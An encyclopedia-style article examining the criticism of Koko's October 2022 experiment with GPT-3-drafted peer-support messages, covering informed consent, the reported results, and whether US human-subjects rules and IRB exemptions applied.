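# Criticism of Koko's GPT-3 Experiment over Informed Consent and Research Ethics

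## What Koko tested in October 2022 and what its co-founder announced

Koko is a nonprofit peer-support service whose users, most of them adolescents, exchange short anonymous messages of encouragement through platforms such as Discord and Telegram. For a few days in October 2022, it let the people writing those messages use drafts generated by GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, described the trial in a Twitter thread on 6 January 2023. Within days, researchers, clinicians and journalists accused Koko of experimenting on vulnerable people without informed consent or ethics review.

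Informed consent is a person's agreement to take part in research after learning its purpose, procedures, risks and alternatives. In the US, an institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that examines research on people before it starts, to judge whether it is safe and whether the researchers should change it. No IRB approved Koko's test, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. Morris maintained that the test would have counted as exempt.

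### Koko and its users

Morris conceived Koko as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, where he struggled with depression and fell behind in his work. Gupta writes in *He sold his mental-health startup to Airbnb* that Morris caught up largely thanks to Stack Overflow, a website where strangers answered his programming questions for free, and wondered whether the same arrangement could work for mental health. He began building the platform in 2015 and raised venture capital with two partners, Kareem Kouddous and Fraser Kelton. After the sale to Airbnb, Morris relaunched Koko as a nonprofit. By January 2023, Kelton worked in product at OpenAI and sat on Koko's advisory board, according to the membership list that the psychologist John Grohol (2023) reproduced in *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*.

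Koko's users were exchanging peer support before the test. *Deep learning for language understanding of mental health concepts* (2018), a study of half a million Koko posts, describes how a user posts a problem along with the most negative interpretation of it that comes to mind, and peers reply and try to offer a more hopeful one. Koko at first gave new users a short tutorial in this reframing, which comes from cognitive behavioural therapy, but switched to one on empathy and optimism as its users got younger.

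When Morris announced the Discord version on Product Hunt's *Koko for Discord* page, more than 5,000 Discord communities had already installed it. He wrote that Koko moderated every exchange and collected no personally identifiable information. New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) cited a figure from Koko's website of over 2 million total users. The service still exists, and in a 2025 interview with Kantor, *We have to reach young people where they are*, Morris described a set of free, self-guided exercises that reaches 199 countries.

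### One message through the test

A person who wants help from Koko on Discord starts with Koko Bot, an automated guide that a journalist tried for Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023). The bot prompts the person to choose a topic, such as friendships, school or eating disorders, and to describe the problem and their "most negative thought" about it. It then sends this to another user and, while the person waits, prompts them to help somebody else. Helpers and recipients are therefore largely the same people, and someone writing a reply may have come to Koko in distress a few minutes earlier.

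Normally the helper picks an opening line, such as "I've been there", and adds a few sentences. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a button-like option added during the October 2022 test to write the reply "With Koko". Choosing it called up a draft from a version of GPT-3 tuned to answer mental-health messages supportively. The helper could send the draft unchanged, edit it or discard it. Koko (2023), in a statement that Morris signed, compared this to the ready-made birthday greeting that a social network offers its users to adapt.

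The recipient then saw the reply with a note that it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". Critics dispute whether this note gave people enough information. Morris told Fast Company Middle East, in *People are using AI for therapy*, that recipients could rate any reply "good", "okay" or "bad". The test's main result comes from these ratings.

Morris called the arrangement a "co-pilot" approach, with humans supervising the AI as needed. These supervisors were the helpers themselves, ordinary users of the service, though Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* described them as "human support workers". John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Gizmodo that peer support can be very effective when people have appropriate training, but that users of systems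 like Koko do not get that training.

How closely the helpers supervised GPT-3 is unknown. Grohol pointed out that Morris never said how many drafts the helpers edited or how heavily. Morris told Vice that over time he could spot replies that the helper had left "largely unedited", so at least some drafts reached recipients with few or no changes.

Advisory Board's *The ethics of using AI chatbots in mental healthcare* (2023) and *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* both wrongly say that Koko used ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, after the test was over. Recipients got single replies, each of which a helper had chosen to send, and did not converse with GPT-3.

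### The reported results

According to the thread, Koko had used GPT-3 to provide support to about 4,000 people and had applied the co-pilot approach to about 30,000 messages. Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those humans wrote on their own (p < .001), and response times fell by 50%, "to well under a minute".

Accounts differ on what the 30,000 figure counts. Gizmodo reported that helpers sent 30,000 AI-assisted messages, and Vice wrote that AI had been used in more than 30,000. According to *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, Koko offered the GPT-3 option on 30,000 posts and helpers accepted it about half the time, which would make roughly 15,000 assisted replies. Morris's wording, "We did this on about 30,000 messages", fits either version. Each recipient would have received on average seven or eight AI-assisted replies if helpers sent all 30,000, and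 about four if they sent half. Koko has not published anything that resolves the discrepancy.

Even if recipients in general liked the two kinds of message equally well, random variation would produce some gap between the average ratings. The result p < .001 means that, in that case, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one Koko observed would be below one in a thousand, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

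The gap could still have been very small, because with this many messages even a small difference would pass the test. For example, if recipients had rated 60% of 15,000 unaided replies and 62% of 15,000 assisted replies "good", p would be under .001. Morris gave no average ratings, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The usual calculation is also valid only if the ratings are independent, but one recipient could rate many replies and one helper could write many. Morris did not say whether he had allowed for this. He later told NBC News that he had no official data to share.

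A larger problem is that helpers chose when to use a draft. Random assignment makes the groups with and without AI similar in other respects, but Morris reported none. Helpers who chose "With Koko" may have been more conscientious or less sure of themselves, or they may have used GPT-3 mainly for certain kinds of post. Any of these differences could raise or lower the ratings even if the drafts were no better or worse.

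*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial with 300 helpers from TalkLife, a service similar to Koko. The researchers randomly assigned the helpers to write replies with or without an AI tool that suggested more empathic wording. They ran the study away from the live platform, using existing posts, and excluded any that concerned suicide or self-harm. Other TalkLife users judged the AI group's replies more empathic 47% of the time and the unaided group's 37% of the time, with the rest tied. On an automatic measure of empathy from 0 to 6, the AI group's replies averaged 1.77 and the unaided group's averaged 1.48.

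About 26 of the 116 helpers in the AI group whose habits the researchers could classify never consulted the tool. Their replies averaged 1.13, well below those of the unaided group, although both wrote without AI. The number is small, but it suggests that people who ignore an optional writing aid can differ from those who use it, even before the aid has any effect. Koko appears to have compared users with non-users, which would have attributed some of that difference to the AI. The trial makes it plausible that AI help can improve peer replies, but it cannot confirm Koko's result because its tool revised what a helper had already written, while GPT-3 supplied the whole draft.

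Readers' suspicion of AI may also have skewed the ratings. For *PeerPen*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people who had tried an AI writing assistant for peer support. The participants expected that once such tools were common, readers would start to doubt replies that a human had written alone. If something similar happened on Koko, it could have lowered the ratings of unaided messages and made the assisted ones look better by comparison. This is speculative, because the interviewees were predicting a reaction that nobody has measured on Koko.

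A rating of "good" shows that a recipient liked a reply when they read it, which is some evidence of comfort but very little evidence of safety. Grohol doubted that the test included any measure of harm. The gain in speed is easier to believe, since a finished draft saves typing, but it is not clearly a benefit. If a helper read a stranger's problem, called up a draft and sent it in well under a minute, they had little time to edit it.

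### "Once people learned"

After giving these figures, Morris wrote that Koko had quickly pulled the feature, explaining, "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work." He added that empathy from a machine "feels weird, empty".

Most readers took this as an admission that Koko had deceived its recipients. The thread opens with "about 4,000 people" who received support, so "people" naturally means the recipients, and saying that they learned something implies they hadn't known it before. The sentence also comes straight after the ratings, which makes it seem that recipients liked the messages and then recoiled when they found out where they came from. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* gives this account, including a fall in the ratings after the discovery. Popular Science wrote that Koko had run the test without informing recipients.

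Morris said this was a misunderstanding. He told Gizmodo that the "people" were himself and his team, and that recipients had known about the AI from the start through the note on each message and an explanation when they joined. He conceded to Vice that he had not put it clearly. He said the flavour of the machine-written replies had become noticeable over time, "at least to me". He told Fast Company Middle East that he had misspoken, and that after a year of playing with the technology he found its messages right in content but did not feel supported by them.

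These interviews are consistent with one another and with the rest of the thread, much of which is about Morris's own reactions to chatbots. They don't fit the sentence itself well, because it refers to people learning that a machine was involved, and Morris and his team, who had built the feature, were the only people who already knew. The most charitable reading is that he misworded the sentence and meant something like "once you learn to recognize these messages".

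Scientific American's later article *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* reports that Koko's leaders found users could often tell when a reply came from a bot, and disliked such replies once they knew. This account again attributes the reaction to users. But Koko has published no ratings from before and after users found out, and if every assisted message carried its note from the first day, there was no later discovery to affect the ratings. The account is therefore weak evidence both that Koko hid the AI from recipients and that recipients turned against it.

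### How the dispute unfolded

- **6 January 2023 (Friday).** Morris posts the thread. More than 1,200 people reply to its first post, most of them critically, by the count in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT*.
- **7 January.** Morris posts clarifications: Koko had not paired people with GPT-3 without their knowledge, the feature was opt-in, and he could have worded his first tweet better. The news site Insider publishes an early report, in which he calls the test "just a product feature explored".
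- **7–8 January.** Koko's statement appears on its blog. It says that the clinical advisory board will discuss IRB approval for future work.
- **10 January.** New Scientist has reported the story by this date. It later revises its article to include Morris's statement that the messages carried a note about Koko Bot.
- **The same week.** Vice and Gizmodo publish their interviews with Morris, and Ars Technica also covers the controversy. On 11 January Gizmodo corrects a sentence about the law on informed consent.
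- **Mid-January.** NBC News publishes its report on the test.

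## Whether recipients gave informed consent

The Belmont Report, a 1978 US statement of research ethics, sets three conditions for informed consent, which Trott lists in *Informed consent is central to research ethics* as information, comprehension and voluntariness. An accurate notice can therefore still be inadequate if readers don't understand it or have no practical way to refuse.

Morris argues that recipients were informed, citing the label on each AI-assisted message, an introduction to the bot at sign-up, and the terms people accepted to use Koko.

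### What recipients had to go on

The label, "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", did not mention GPT-3 or AI. Recipients already knew Koko Bot as the service's guide, so in October 2022 they could reasonably have thought that the helper had used one of the bot's stock opening lines, when a language model might have written the whole reply. Grohol called the wording cryptic.

The introduction at sign-up may have been no clearer. Morris told Vice that users "were introduced to this concept during onboarding", which could mean either AI-drafted replies or just the bot itself. The test lasted only a few days, so people who had joined earlier would have seen the introduction before the GPT-3 option existed, unless Koko sent them a new notice. A screenshot in Good Good Good's *Meet the Nonprofit Helping Teens Find Mental Health Help On Social Media* shows Koko Bot introducing peer support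 to a newcomer without mentioning AI drafts, but it is undated and so doesn't establish what people saw in October 2022.

*Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* reports Morris's view that further consent was unnecessary because users had signed the standard agreement. Malwarebytes' *"Just awful" experiment points suicidal teens at chatbot* (2023), an article about the separate crisis-resources study, describes terms under which Koko could share users' anonymous data and use it for research. These terms cover the analysis of what people write but don't tell them that they may receive something experimental in return. A person could be happy for researchers to study their post but still object to a language model answering it.

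In *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, Edwards quotes the introduction to Koko's Discord server, which advertised "real people who truly get you". A person did choose and send every reply, so the promise was not plainly false, but anyone who relied on it had less reason to suspect that software had written the text.

On the evidence of Morris's public replies, recipients had only part of what consent requires:

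| Element of consent | What recipients had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Terms allowing research on anonymous data | Notice that Koko was comparing replies with and without GPT-3 |
| Procedures | The label and an introduction to Koko Bot | A clear statement that a language model would process their post and might draft the whole answer |
| Foreseeable risks | No warning that Morris described | Notice that a draft might be inappropriate or feel impersonal |
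| Alternatives | No choice that Morris described | The option of replies written by people alone |
| Freedom to refuse | The ability to skip a labelled message | A chance to decline beforehand |

Morris told Vice that recipients could decide whether to read a labelled message, but this is much weaker than being able to refuse. GPT-3 drafted its answers from the text of recipients' posts, so it had already processed a post by the time the label appeared. Recipients who skipped the message also went without the support they had asked for, at least until another helper replied. Grohol concluded that users had no real way of opting out.

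Koko could easily have fixed much of this, since Koko Bot already sent messages to every recipient. It could have included a short notice: "We're testing an AI program that suggests replies to the people who answer you. It will read your post, and its suggestions may be wrong or impersonal. You can choose replies written only by people, and you'll still get help."

Short notices can leave out information that people want. In *Can We Do Better Than a Consent Form?*, Nebeker describes how a team at the University of California San Diego cut a health study's consent form from 6,424 words to 679 and lowered its reading level from 12th to ninth grade. The shorter form still didn't answer reasonable questions about privacy, third-party access and what would happen to the data afterwards. In a later survey by her team, 55% of the participants who gave feedback raised questions that neither the original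 nor the simplified text answered. A notice on Koko would have needed some way for people to ask for more information.

### What helpers agreed to

Morris defended the feature as "opt-in", but it was opt-in only for helpers. In a feature for Nature, Graber-Stiehl (2023) reports that each draft came with a disclaimer that began "I'm just a robot", but that helpers did not know at the time that GPT-3 had written the drafts.

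This is hard to reconcile with Morris's tweet that "everyone knew about the feature", unless he meant that everyone knew Koko Bot was offering longer suggestions. A helper who believes that a bot is offering prepared answers has less reason to check them carefully than one who knows that a language model has just composed them. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked in Vice who would be accountable for a harmful suggestion, and whether Koko was pushing that responsibility onto the community members who chose to use the AI.

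Graber-Stiehl's account also weakens the case that recipients understood the label. Helpers saw a disclaimer and the complete, unedited draft. If they didn't know they were using GPT-3, recipients are unlikely to have worked it out from a shorter note.

### Deception and the lack of a consent process

Public debate often conflated two criticisms, one about deception and the other about consent and ethics review. Luke Stark, who studies information and media at Western University in Ontario, told Vice that it is unethical to deceive research participants without good reason, and that deceiving potentially vulnerable people should always raise concern. Elizabeth Marquis, a user-experience researcher at MathWorks, said that it was hard to judge an experiment from a Twitter thread, but objected that Morris had run one through a peer-support app with no mention of a consent process or ethics review.

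Stark's charge depends on Koko having misled people, which Morris disputes by claiming that Koko labelled the messages from the start. If that is true, Koko did not conceal that a bot had helped, and its conduct was closer to incomplete disclosure, which Trott distinguishes from deception. Researchers don't have to explain every hypothesis to their participants. In a Turing test, for instance, where people try to tell a computer from a human, researchers need not reveal in advance which one a participant is talking to, though they should do so afterwards. But those participants know that they are in a study.

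Trott was writing about a clearer case of deception, on the Reddit forum Change My View. In 2025, the forum's moderators told members that researchers had used language models to post arguments there under invented identities, including that of a Black man. The researchers acknowledged that they had not disclosed the AI, and said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Koko invented no identities, and a real person sent each message.

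The comparison also shows a weakness in Morris's position. The usual excuse for leaving people uninformed is that the knowledge would spoil the experiment. Morris could not use that excuse for the October 2022 test, because he maintained that everyone already knew. If so, asking them first would have done little harm. He did make a similar argument about the crisis-resources study, telling Motherboard, Vice's technology section, that asking for consent might have led people not to take part.

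Disclosure from the start does not resolve Marquis's objection. Morris replied that "every individual has to provide consent when using the service", which implies that Koko did not ask separately for consent to the experiment. Agreeing to use a peer-support service does not cover a trial that changes who, or what, writes the support.

Grohol objected to the claim that "everyone knew" on different grounds, saying that an outside researcher could not verify it. He is right that a label on a message is evidence of what Koko displayed but doesn't establish what people noticed or understood. Koko could have asked a sample of recipients what they thought "in collaboration with Koko Bot" meant, but Morris has not reported any such check.

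### Distress, age and risk

Most people ignore small notices on websites, usually without much harm. The risk was greater on Koko because a person in distress may be less able to weigh a notice, and refusing has worse consequences when it means waiting longer for help. John Torous, the psychiatrist who spoke to Gizmodo, argued that anyone using technology outside the standard of care should "overly disclose" what they are doing, especially to people seeking emergency or peer support. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, said in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT* that people with mental health issues require clear consent, including notification that the AI is experimental.

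Koko's users may still have been able to decide for themselves. *Informed Consent*, an encyclopedia entry on mental healthcare, notes that many people with mental illness can make medical decisions at least much of the time. Their vulnerability is a reason to explain more clearly and make refusal easier, not to assume that asking them is pointless.

Koko's website described most of its users as adolescents, according to New Scientist. Morris gave no ages for the 4,000 recipients, but many were probably under 18 unless the test drew an unusual group. Adolescents have less experience in judging advice, and researchers ordinarily seek a parent's permission as well as the young person's own agreement. Requiring parental permission would have been awkward on an anonymous service and might have driven away teenagers who could not talk to their parents, but Koko could still have asked the teenagers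 themselves.

Morris also said that the test "imposed no further risk to users", and this claim has some merit. Without AI, recipients would have received replies from untrained strangers, which could also be clumsy or harmful, and a decent GPT-3 draft might have improved on them. The helper could also reject a bad suggestion before it reached the recipient. In Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023), Morris mentioned research on using machine learning to identify people in crisis and connect them to services such as the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. Sending people at high risk to a crisis line would reduce the chance that they got a dangerous reply from anyone.

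These replies address a charge of recklessness. They don't show that recipients gave informed consent, because a safeguard protects people whether or not they know about the experiment. They also don't establish how large the risk was. Torous said that the technology was untested for health care and could clearly give inappropriate or ineffective advice.

### Whether recipients would have cared

Leaving AI authorship unclear would be a minor failing if it made no difference to recipients. Recipients rated the assisted messages higher even though each carried a label, but this suggests that AI authorship did not matter to them only if they read and understood the label. If they overlooked it, the ratings do not measure how people react to support they know AI has written. Koko's published results do not show whether recipients noticed and understood the label.

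Morris provided some of the best evidence that authorship mattered. He told Gizmodo that messages on the platform felt better when he could sense that a person had written more of them. In Koko's statement, he compared machine-assisted support to the fourth "congratulations on your work anniversary" message on LinkedIn, which feels less sincere than one from somebody who knows you. He later told Scientific American that people seem to prefer "the messiness of human interactions" even when they are somewhat less efficient and lower in quality. These views are hard to reconcile with the idea that recipients had no interest in knowing whether a machine had helped write their messages.

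Grohol writes that Morris and his team had already released the bot on two Reddit forums in January 2017, without notice or users' consent. Users were angry that it analysed their words when they had not opted in, and the bot did not last long. This is a critic's account, and the users' complaint was more about unrequested monitoring than about who wrote the replies. But the episode suggests that Koko had reason to expect people in distress to mind meeting a bot they hadn't agreed to.

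Medical Xpress' *Can chatbots be therapists?* (2023) describes an experiment by researchers at MIT and in Arizona, who found that priming people's beliefs about an AI could make it seem more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. This gives some support to Morris's intuition that a message's origin affects how it feels. However, the researchers changed how they presented an AI, and did not compare the same supportive message with and without a label saying that AI wrote it. That comparison on Koko would have been much more informative than the ratings Morris published.

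The public reaction to the thread is weaker evidence, because most of the people who responded were not Koko users. In *Public Versus Academic Discourse on ChatGPT in Health Care*, Baxter, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 6,138 tweets about ChatGPT and health from December 2022 to March 2023, a period that includes the dispute. Among the non-neutral tweets, they found mostly positive sentiment about AI in health care, but also concern about its suitability for mental health support. People who are comfortable with AI handling hospital paperwork may feel differently about its use when they have confided in someone.

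Koko needed to ask recipients for consent even if some would not have objected, because it couldn't know which ones would. Some might have welcomed a GPT-3 draft, particularly if it came faster, and others might have wanted a person's own words even if they were worse. Morris's thread mentioned Woebot, a mental-health chatbot that, as Popular Science noted, tells users from the outset that they will be talking to a machine.

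### How the TalkLife researchers handled consent

The TalkLife trial by Sharma and colleagues, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in January 2023, tested a similar idea with very different protections. The researchers advertised to TalkLife users who had just replied to someone, and those who clicked through saw a consent form on the first page. Participants answered posts from 2012 to 2020, so no live support seeker received an AI-assisted message.

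Scientific American describes the people who preferred the AI-assisted texts as "recipients", but they were a separate group of 50 TalkLife users who compared 1,390 pairs of replies, not the support seekers who had written the posts. The one gap in the consent arrangements was that TalkLife gave permission to use the old posts, but the paper does not describe asking the people who had written them.

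The University of Washington's IRB determined that the study was exempt, but the researchers still used a consent form. So even if Morris was right that Koko's test would have been exempt, that would not explain why Koko didn't ask its users for consent.

The trial also gives some idea of the risk. Helpers could flag anything inappropriate or unsafe, and they flagged about 3% of the 1,939 sets of AI suggestions they requested. Most of these were just irrelevant, but despite an automatic filter, one suggestion contained a term related to self-harm and another was offensive ("It's a bad face"). At that rate of about one serious problem per thousand requests, 15,000 to 30,000 drafts on Koko would have included roughly 15 to 30 such problems. The true number could be far lower or higher, since the TalkLife tool used a model adapted from GPT-2 and Koko's helpers could discard bad drafts. Even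 so, the estimate is high enough that the claim of "no further risk" needed testing.

The raters in the TalkLife trial judged replies to other people's troubles, so the trial could measure how much empathy a reply expressed but not whether the person in distress felt it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and said that collecting ratings from support seekers would involve ethical risks. Koko did collect ratings from support seekers. It could have started as the TalkLife researchers did, with consenting helpers and old posts, and then invited recipients to join a live test.

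## Whether the test was human-subjects research that needed ethics review

The University of Washington's IRB examined the TalkLife trial and found it exempt. No IRB examined Koko's October 2022 test, but Morris told Vice that if it had been a university study, it "would fall under an 'exempt' category of research". His reasons were that Koko had no plan to publish the results, collected nothing that could identify anyone and obtained consent from everyone who used the service. He added that similar but more complex Koko research had been exempt.

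"Exempt" is a term from the Common Rule, the US federal policy on research with human subjects. Whether the rule requires review depends on four questions, taken in order: whether it binds the organization, whether the activity is research, whether the research involves human subjects, and whether it falls into an exempt category. Only human-subjects research can be exempt, so Morris, taken literally, conceded that the test would have counted as such. But he also called it "just a product feature explored", according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Furor over use of ChatGPT in mental healthcare* (2023), which suggests that it was not research at all. These are different defences, and either would be enough if it held.

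### Whether the rule bound Koko

*Considerations for the Use of Human Participants in Vector Biology Research* quotes the Common Rule as covering research "conducted, supported or otherwise subject to regulation by any federal department or agency". Morris said that Koko had no federal funding. If that is right, and no federal agency was otherwise involved, the rule did not require Koko to seek review, regardless of the answers to the other three questions.

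Many of the scientists who criticized Koko would rarely have encountered this gap in their own work. Institutions that receive federal research money can promise to follow the Common Rule in all their studies, whoever funds them. In *There Oughta Be a Law* (2020), Michelle Meyer, who studies research ethics and law, cites an estimate that 74% to 90% have done so. Almost all academic institutions require IRB review of privately funded research, whether or not they have made this promise. Federal regulators proposed in 2015 to extend the rule to more clinical trials, but dropped the idea in 2017. Even that proposal was limited to institutions with federal research funding, so it would not have applied to a nonprofit that had none.

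Two news sites that covered the dispute initially overstated the law. Edwards wrote in Ars Technica that it was illegal in the US to do research on people without informed consent unless an IRB waived the requirement. In an update, he explained that the law applies only to federal research projects. He also changed his description of the critics' accusation, from Koko violating "ethical rules" to Koko violating "prevailing ethical norms".

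Gizmodo's report originally included a similar sentence, preserved by Gizmodo Australia, which said that experimenting on people without informed consent was illegal "in academic or medical contexts". Gizmodo corrected this because IRBs sometimes grant exceptions. They do, but the correction doesn't address the more important issue of who has to follow the rule. The corrected article also says that if you run a private company offering mental health support outside a formal medical setting, you "can basically do whatever you want to your customers". This overstates the company's freedom, since it can still be liable for fraud or negligence, for example.

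Other federal research rules probably didn't cover Koko's test either. *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research* identifies two besides the Common Rule: the privacy rule under HIPAA, the US health-information law, which covers only some biomedical research, and the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of studies involving the products it regulates. The agency's rules apply to MRI scanners because they are medical devices. They would have applied to Koko only if its GPT-3 feature was also a medical device, which would depend largely on whether Koko intended it to treat or diagnose illness. Petrie-Flom Center (2023), a health-law centre at Harvard, notes that, except in federally regulated research, the US has no general law protecting people's right to make their own decisions when AI affects them.

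State law is less clear. Koko gave San Francisco as its address in a 2022 paper, and California has a statute on medical experiments that doesn't depend on federal funding. It requires informed consent for procedures that damage or penetrate tissue, and for using a drug, device, radiation or biological substance on a person in ways not reasonably related to improving their health. It also covers investigational drugs and devices and the withholding of medical treatment. On a plain reading, a short message of encouragement doesn't fall into any of these categories, unless the software that drafted it counts as a device.

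Maryland's statute is much broader. It requires anyone who conducts research on a human subject to follow the federal regulations, and it expressly includes research that those regulations would not otherwise cover. Koko had users across the US, presumably including some in Maryland. It is uncertain whether the state could enforce the law against a California nonprofit that reached those users through Discord. If it could, the other three questions would have legal consequences for Koko.

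### Whether it was research

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. Koko's test was at least partly systematic, because Koko compared the ratings of assisted and unaided messages, measured response times and calculated a p-value. It is harder to tell whether Koko designed the test to produce generalizable knowledge. A company that tries a new button for a few days to decide whether to keep it is learning about its own product, whereas one that tests whether people accept empathy from machines is seeking more general knowledge.

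Morris's statements offer some support for both answers. He told Insider that the test explored a product feature, and Koko withdrew the feature within days. But in his thread he drew conclusions about machine empathy in general, and he told Vice that he had wanted to restrain enthusiasm about GPT-3 replacing therapists. That aim could have been an afterthought. The definition of research depends on the test's purpose when Koko set it up, and the thread is only indirect evidence of what Morris intended three months earlier.

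Morris relied more heavily on the fact that he did not plan to publish. Edwards reports a tweet in which he said the test "would be exempt" for this reason. But the definition of research does not depend on publication. The federal Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees the rule for the US health department, says in its guidance on quality improvement that a project can be research even if nobody intends to publish it. People also often publish accounts of projects that were not research. If an intention not to publish were enough for an exemption, investigators could avoid review by keeping their results private, and nobody outside would learn of any harm. Morris also announced his main results on Twitter, though without the detail of a paper.

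The test's weak design does not show that it wasn't research, since a badly controlled study can still be an attempt to reach a general conclusion. Random assignment would not have settled the question either. Meyer cites a health system that ran randomized projects as quality improvement. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, reports an earlier Koko trial and likewise describes random assignment to different versions of the app as part of "ongoing quality improvement efforts". Koko used the same assignment tool to test such things as the platform's colours.

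An IRB could therefore have decided either way on whether the October 2022 test was human-subjects research. The case for calling it research is somewhat stronger, because the test involved a comparison and Morris drew conclusions from it, but a short trial of an optional feature is a borderline case.

### Whether users were human subjects

Morris's point about anonymity is easier to assess. He said that Koko collected no email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses or usernames. An advisory committee to HHS, the US health department, quotes the relevant definition in its 2022 recommendations on reviewing AI research. A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator does either of two things:

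- obtains information "through intervention or interaction with the individual" and uses, studies or analyses it; or
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information.

Meeting either criterion is enough to make someone a human subject, and anonymity rules out only the second. A researcher who gives people an experimental treatment and records how they respond is studying human subjects even if they never give their names. If the October 2022 test was research, Koko did much the same thing when it changed how the replies people received were written and asked them to rate the results. The helpers would have been subjects too, since Koko offered them drafts and measured how fast they replied.

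Vice made a related mistake when it reported that IRB oversight is required for research involving human subjects "and access to identifiable private information". Such access is one of two alternatives, but Vice, like Morris, treated it as a condition that every study must meet.

The information may also have been less anonymous than he suggested. Koko's users write about their own troubles, and a post can contain revealing details even without a name attached. The committee warned that removing identifiers no longer guarantees anonymity, and it described much AI research as "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective". It was mostly concerned with researchers who reuse existing data, and Koko went further by intervening in a live service.

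### Whether it would have been exempt

The exemption that best fits Koko's test is for "benign behavioral interventions". These must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect. The investigator must also have no reason to think that subjects will find them offensive or embarrassing. Subjects must be adults who agree in advance to both the intervention and the collection of information. Researchers may deceive them about the nature or purpose of the study only if they agreed beforehand to being misled. Keeping the records anonymous satisfies one further condition, but the others still apply.

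The age limit would have been a problem for Koko's test. *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* (Morris, Kouddous and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2017 survey of 496 Koko users whose average age was 18.24, with a standard deviation of 5.80, so a substantial share must have been under 18. Unless Koko excluded minors from the test, which Morris never said it did, this exemption could not have covered all of it.

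For adults, the main obstacle is that accepting Koko's general terms did not clearly amount to agreeing in advance to this intervention. Morris has a better case that a single supportive reply is brief and unlikely to do lasting harm. An IRB would still have wanted to know what happened when the person asking for help was suicidal.

Other exemptions are less likely to apply. One covers surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour, but Koko also changed the replies that people received. Another covers secondary research, meaning the reuse of information collected for a different purpose. Morris might argue that the GPT-3 feature was an ordinary product change and that Koko only analysed its records afterwards. This is probably his best argument for exemption, but it fails if Koko introduced the feature as part of an investigation, such as a comparison of the ratings, because the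 data would then not be secondary.

In a tweet that Edwards reproduced, Daniel Shoskes, a former IRB member and chair, accused Morris of doing research on a vulnerable population "without IRB approval or exemption (YOU don't get to decide)" and advised him to "lawyer up". Shoskes is right that investigators don't normally decide whether their own studies are exempt. The regulations don't specify who must decide, but the Office for Human Research Protections recommends that institutions not leave it to investigators, because of the potential conflict of interest. That recommendation is for institutions under the Common Rule, so it did not bind Koko if the rule didn't. The legal threat implied by "lawyer up" was therefore weaker than it sounded, but a nonprofit testing its own product has the same potential conflict of interest.

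### Koko's earlier research

Morris did not name the earlier research that he said was exempt. The 2018 paper is the closest match in subject. For its first part, Morris and colleagues built a bot that searched old Koko posts for one resembling a new user's problem, then offered a reply that someone had written to the old post. The replies appeared as the bot's own, and the researchers did not tell users where they came from. Over a month in 2016, users rated 79.2% of the bot's 3,770 replies "ok" or "good", but they preferred replies from their peers.

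In a controlled experiment in January 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 1,284 new users to two groups. Everyone received replies written by peers, but Koko Bot told one group that the first reply came from a robot. In that group, 51.6% rated the reply "good", compared with 60.6% of those who knew that a person had written it. This experiment isolated the effect of the label, which the October 2022 ratings could not. So Morris had evidence, more than four years before the GPT-3 test, that some users cared whether a machine had written their support.

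For consent, the paper describes a user agreement that allowed Koko to share usage data for research. The agreement did not tell people that the bot might mislead them about who had written a reply. Even if an IRB had found the experiment exempt, it could not have relied on the exemption for benign behavioural interventions, which took effect only in January 2019. An exemption also covers only the study it was granted for. It would be some evidence of how an IRB might treat a similar project, but GPT-3 composed new text, whereas the 2016 bot drew on replies written by people, excluding any rated "bad" or quarantined by Koko's moderators.

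Two other Koko papers report ethics review decisions that were not, strictly speaking, exemptions. In one, Jaroszewski and colleagues tested a short exercise meant to persuade people in crisis to use services such as hotlines. Of the 652 who answered a follow-up, 48.9% of those assigned to the exercise reported using a crisis service, against 39.8% of the rest. Harvard's IRB approved the analysis of "preexisting, anonymous data", but the researchers also write that they developed the exercise and implemented the trial as a formal test of it. The data predated the approved analysis only because Koko, where Morris worked, had already run the experiment.

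The other paper, *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, Morris and Schleider, 2022), evaluated three online exercises that Koko offered on the social network, one of them for teenagers who self-harmed. Because the data were anonymous and came from a programme evaluation, the study was "deemed as nonhuman subjects research in consultation with" Stony Brook University's IRB. Morris may have been using "exempt" loosely for any finding that spared a study full review. But a finding that a university's work involves no human subjects does not show that an experiment is harmless enough to be exempt.

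### The crisis-resources study

The difference mattered when critics turned to a study Koko had run in August and September 2022, just before the GPT-3 test. In *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of helping young people who post about suicide or self-harm on social media. Koko used more than a thousand keywords to find people at risk on platforms including Discord, Tumblr and Telegram, and directed them to its chatbot. The 374 participants were aged 18 to 25.

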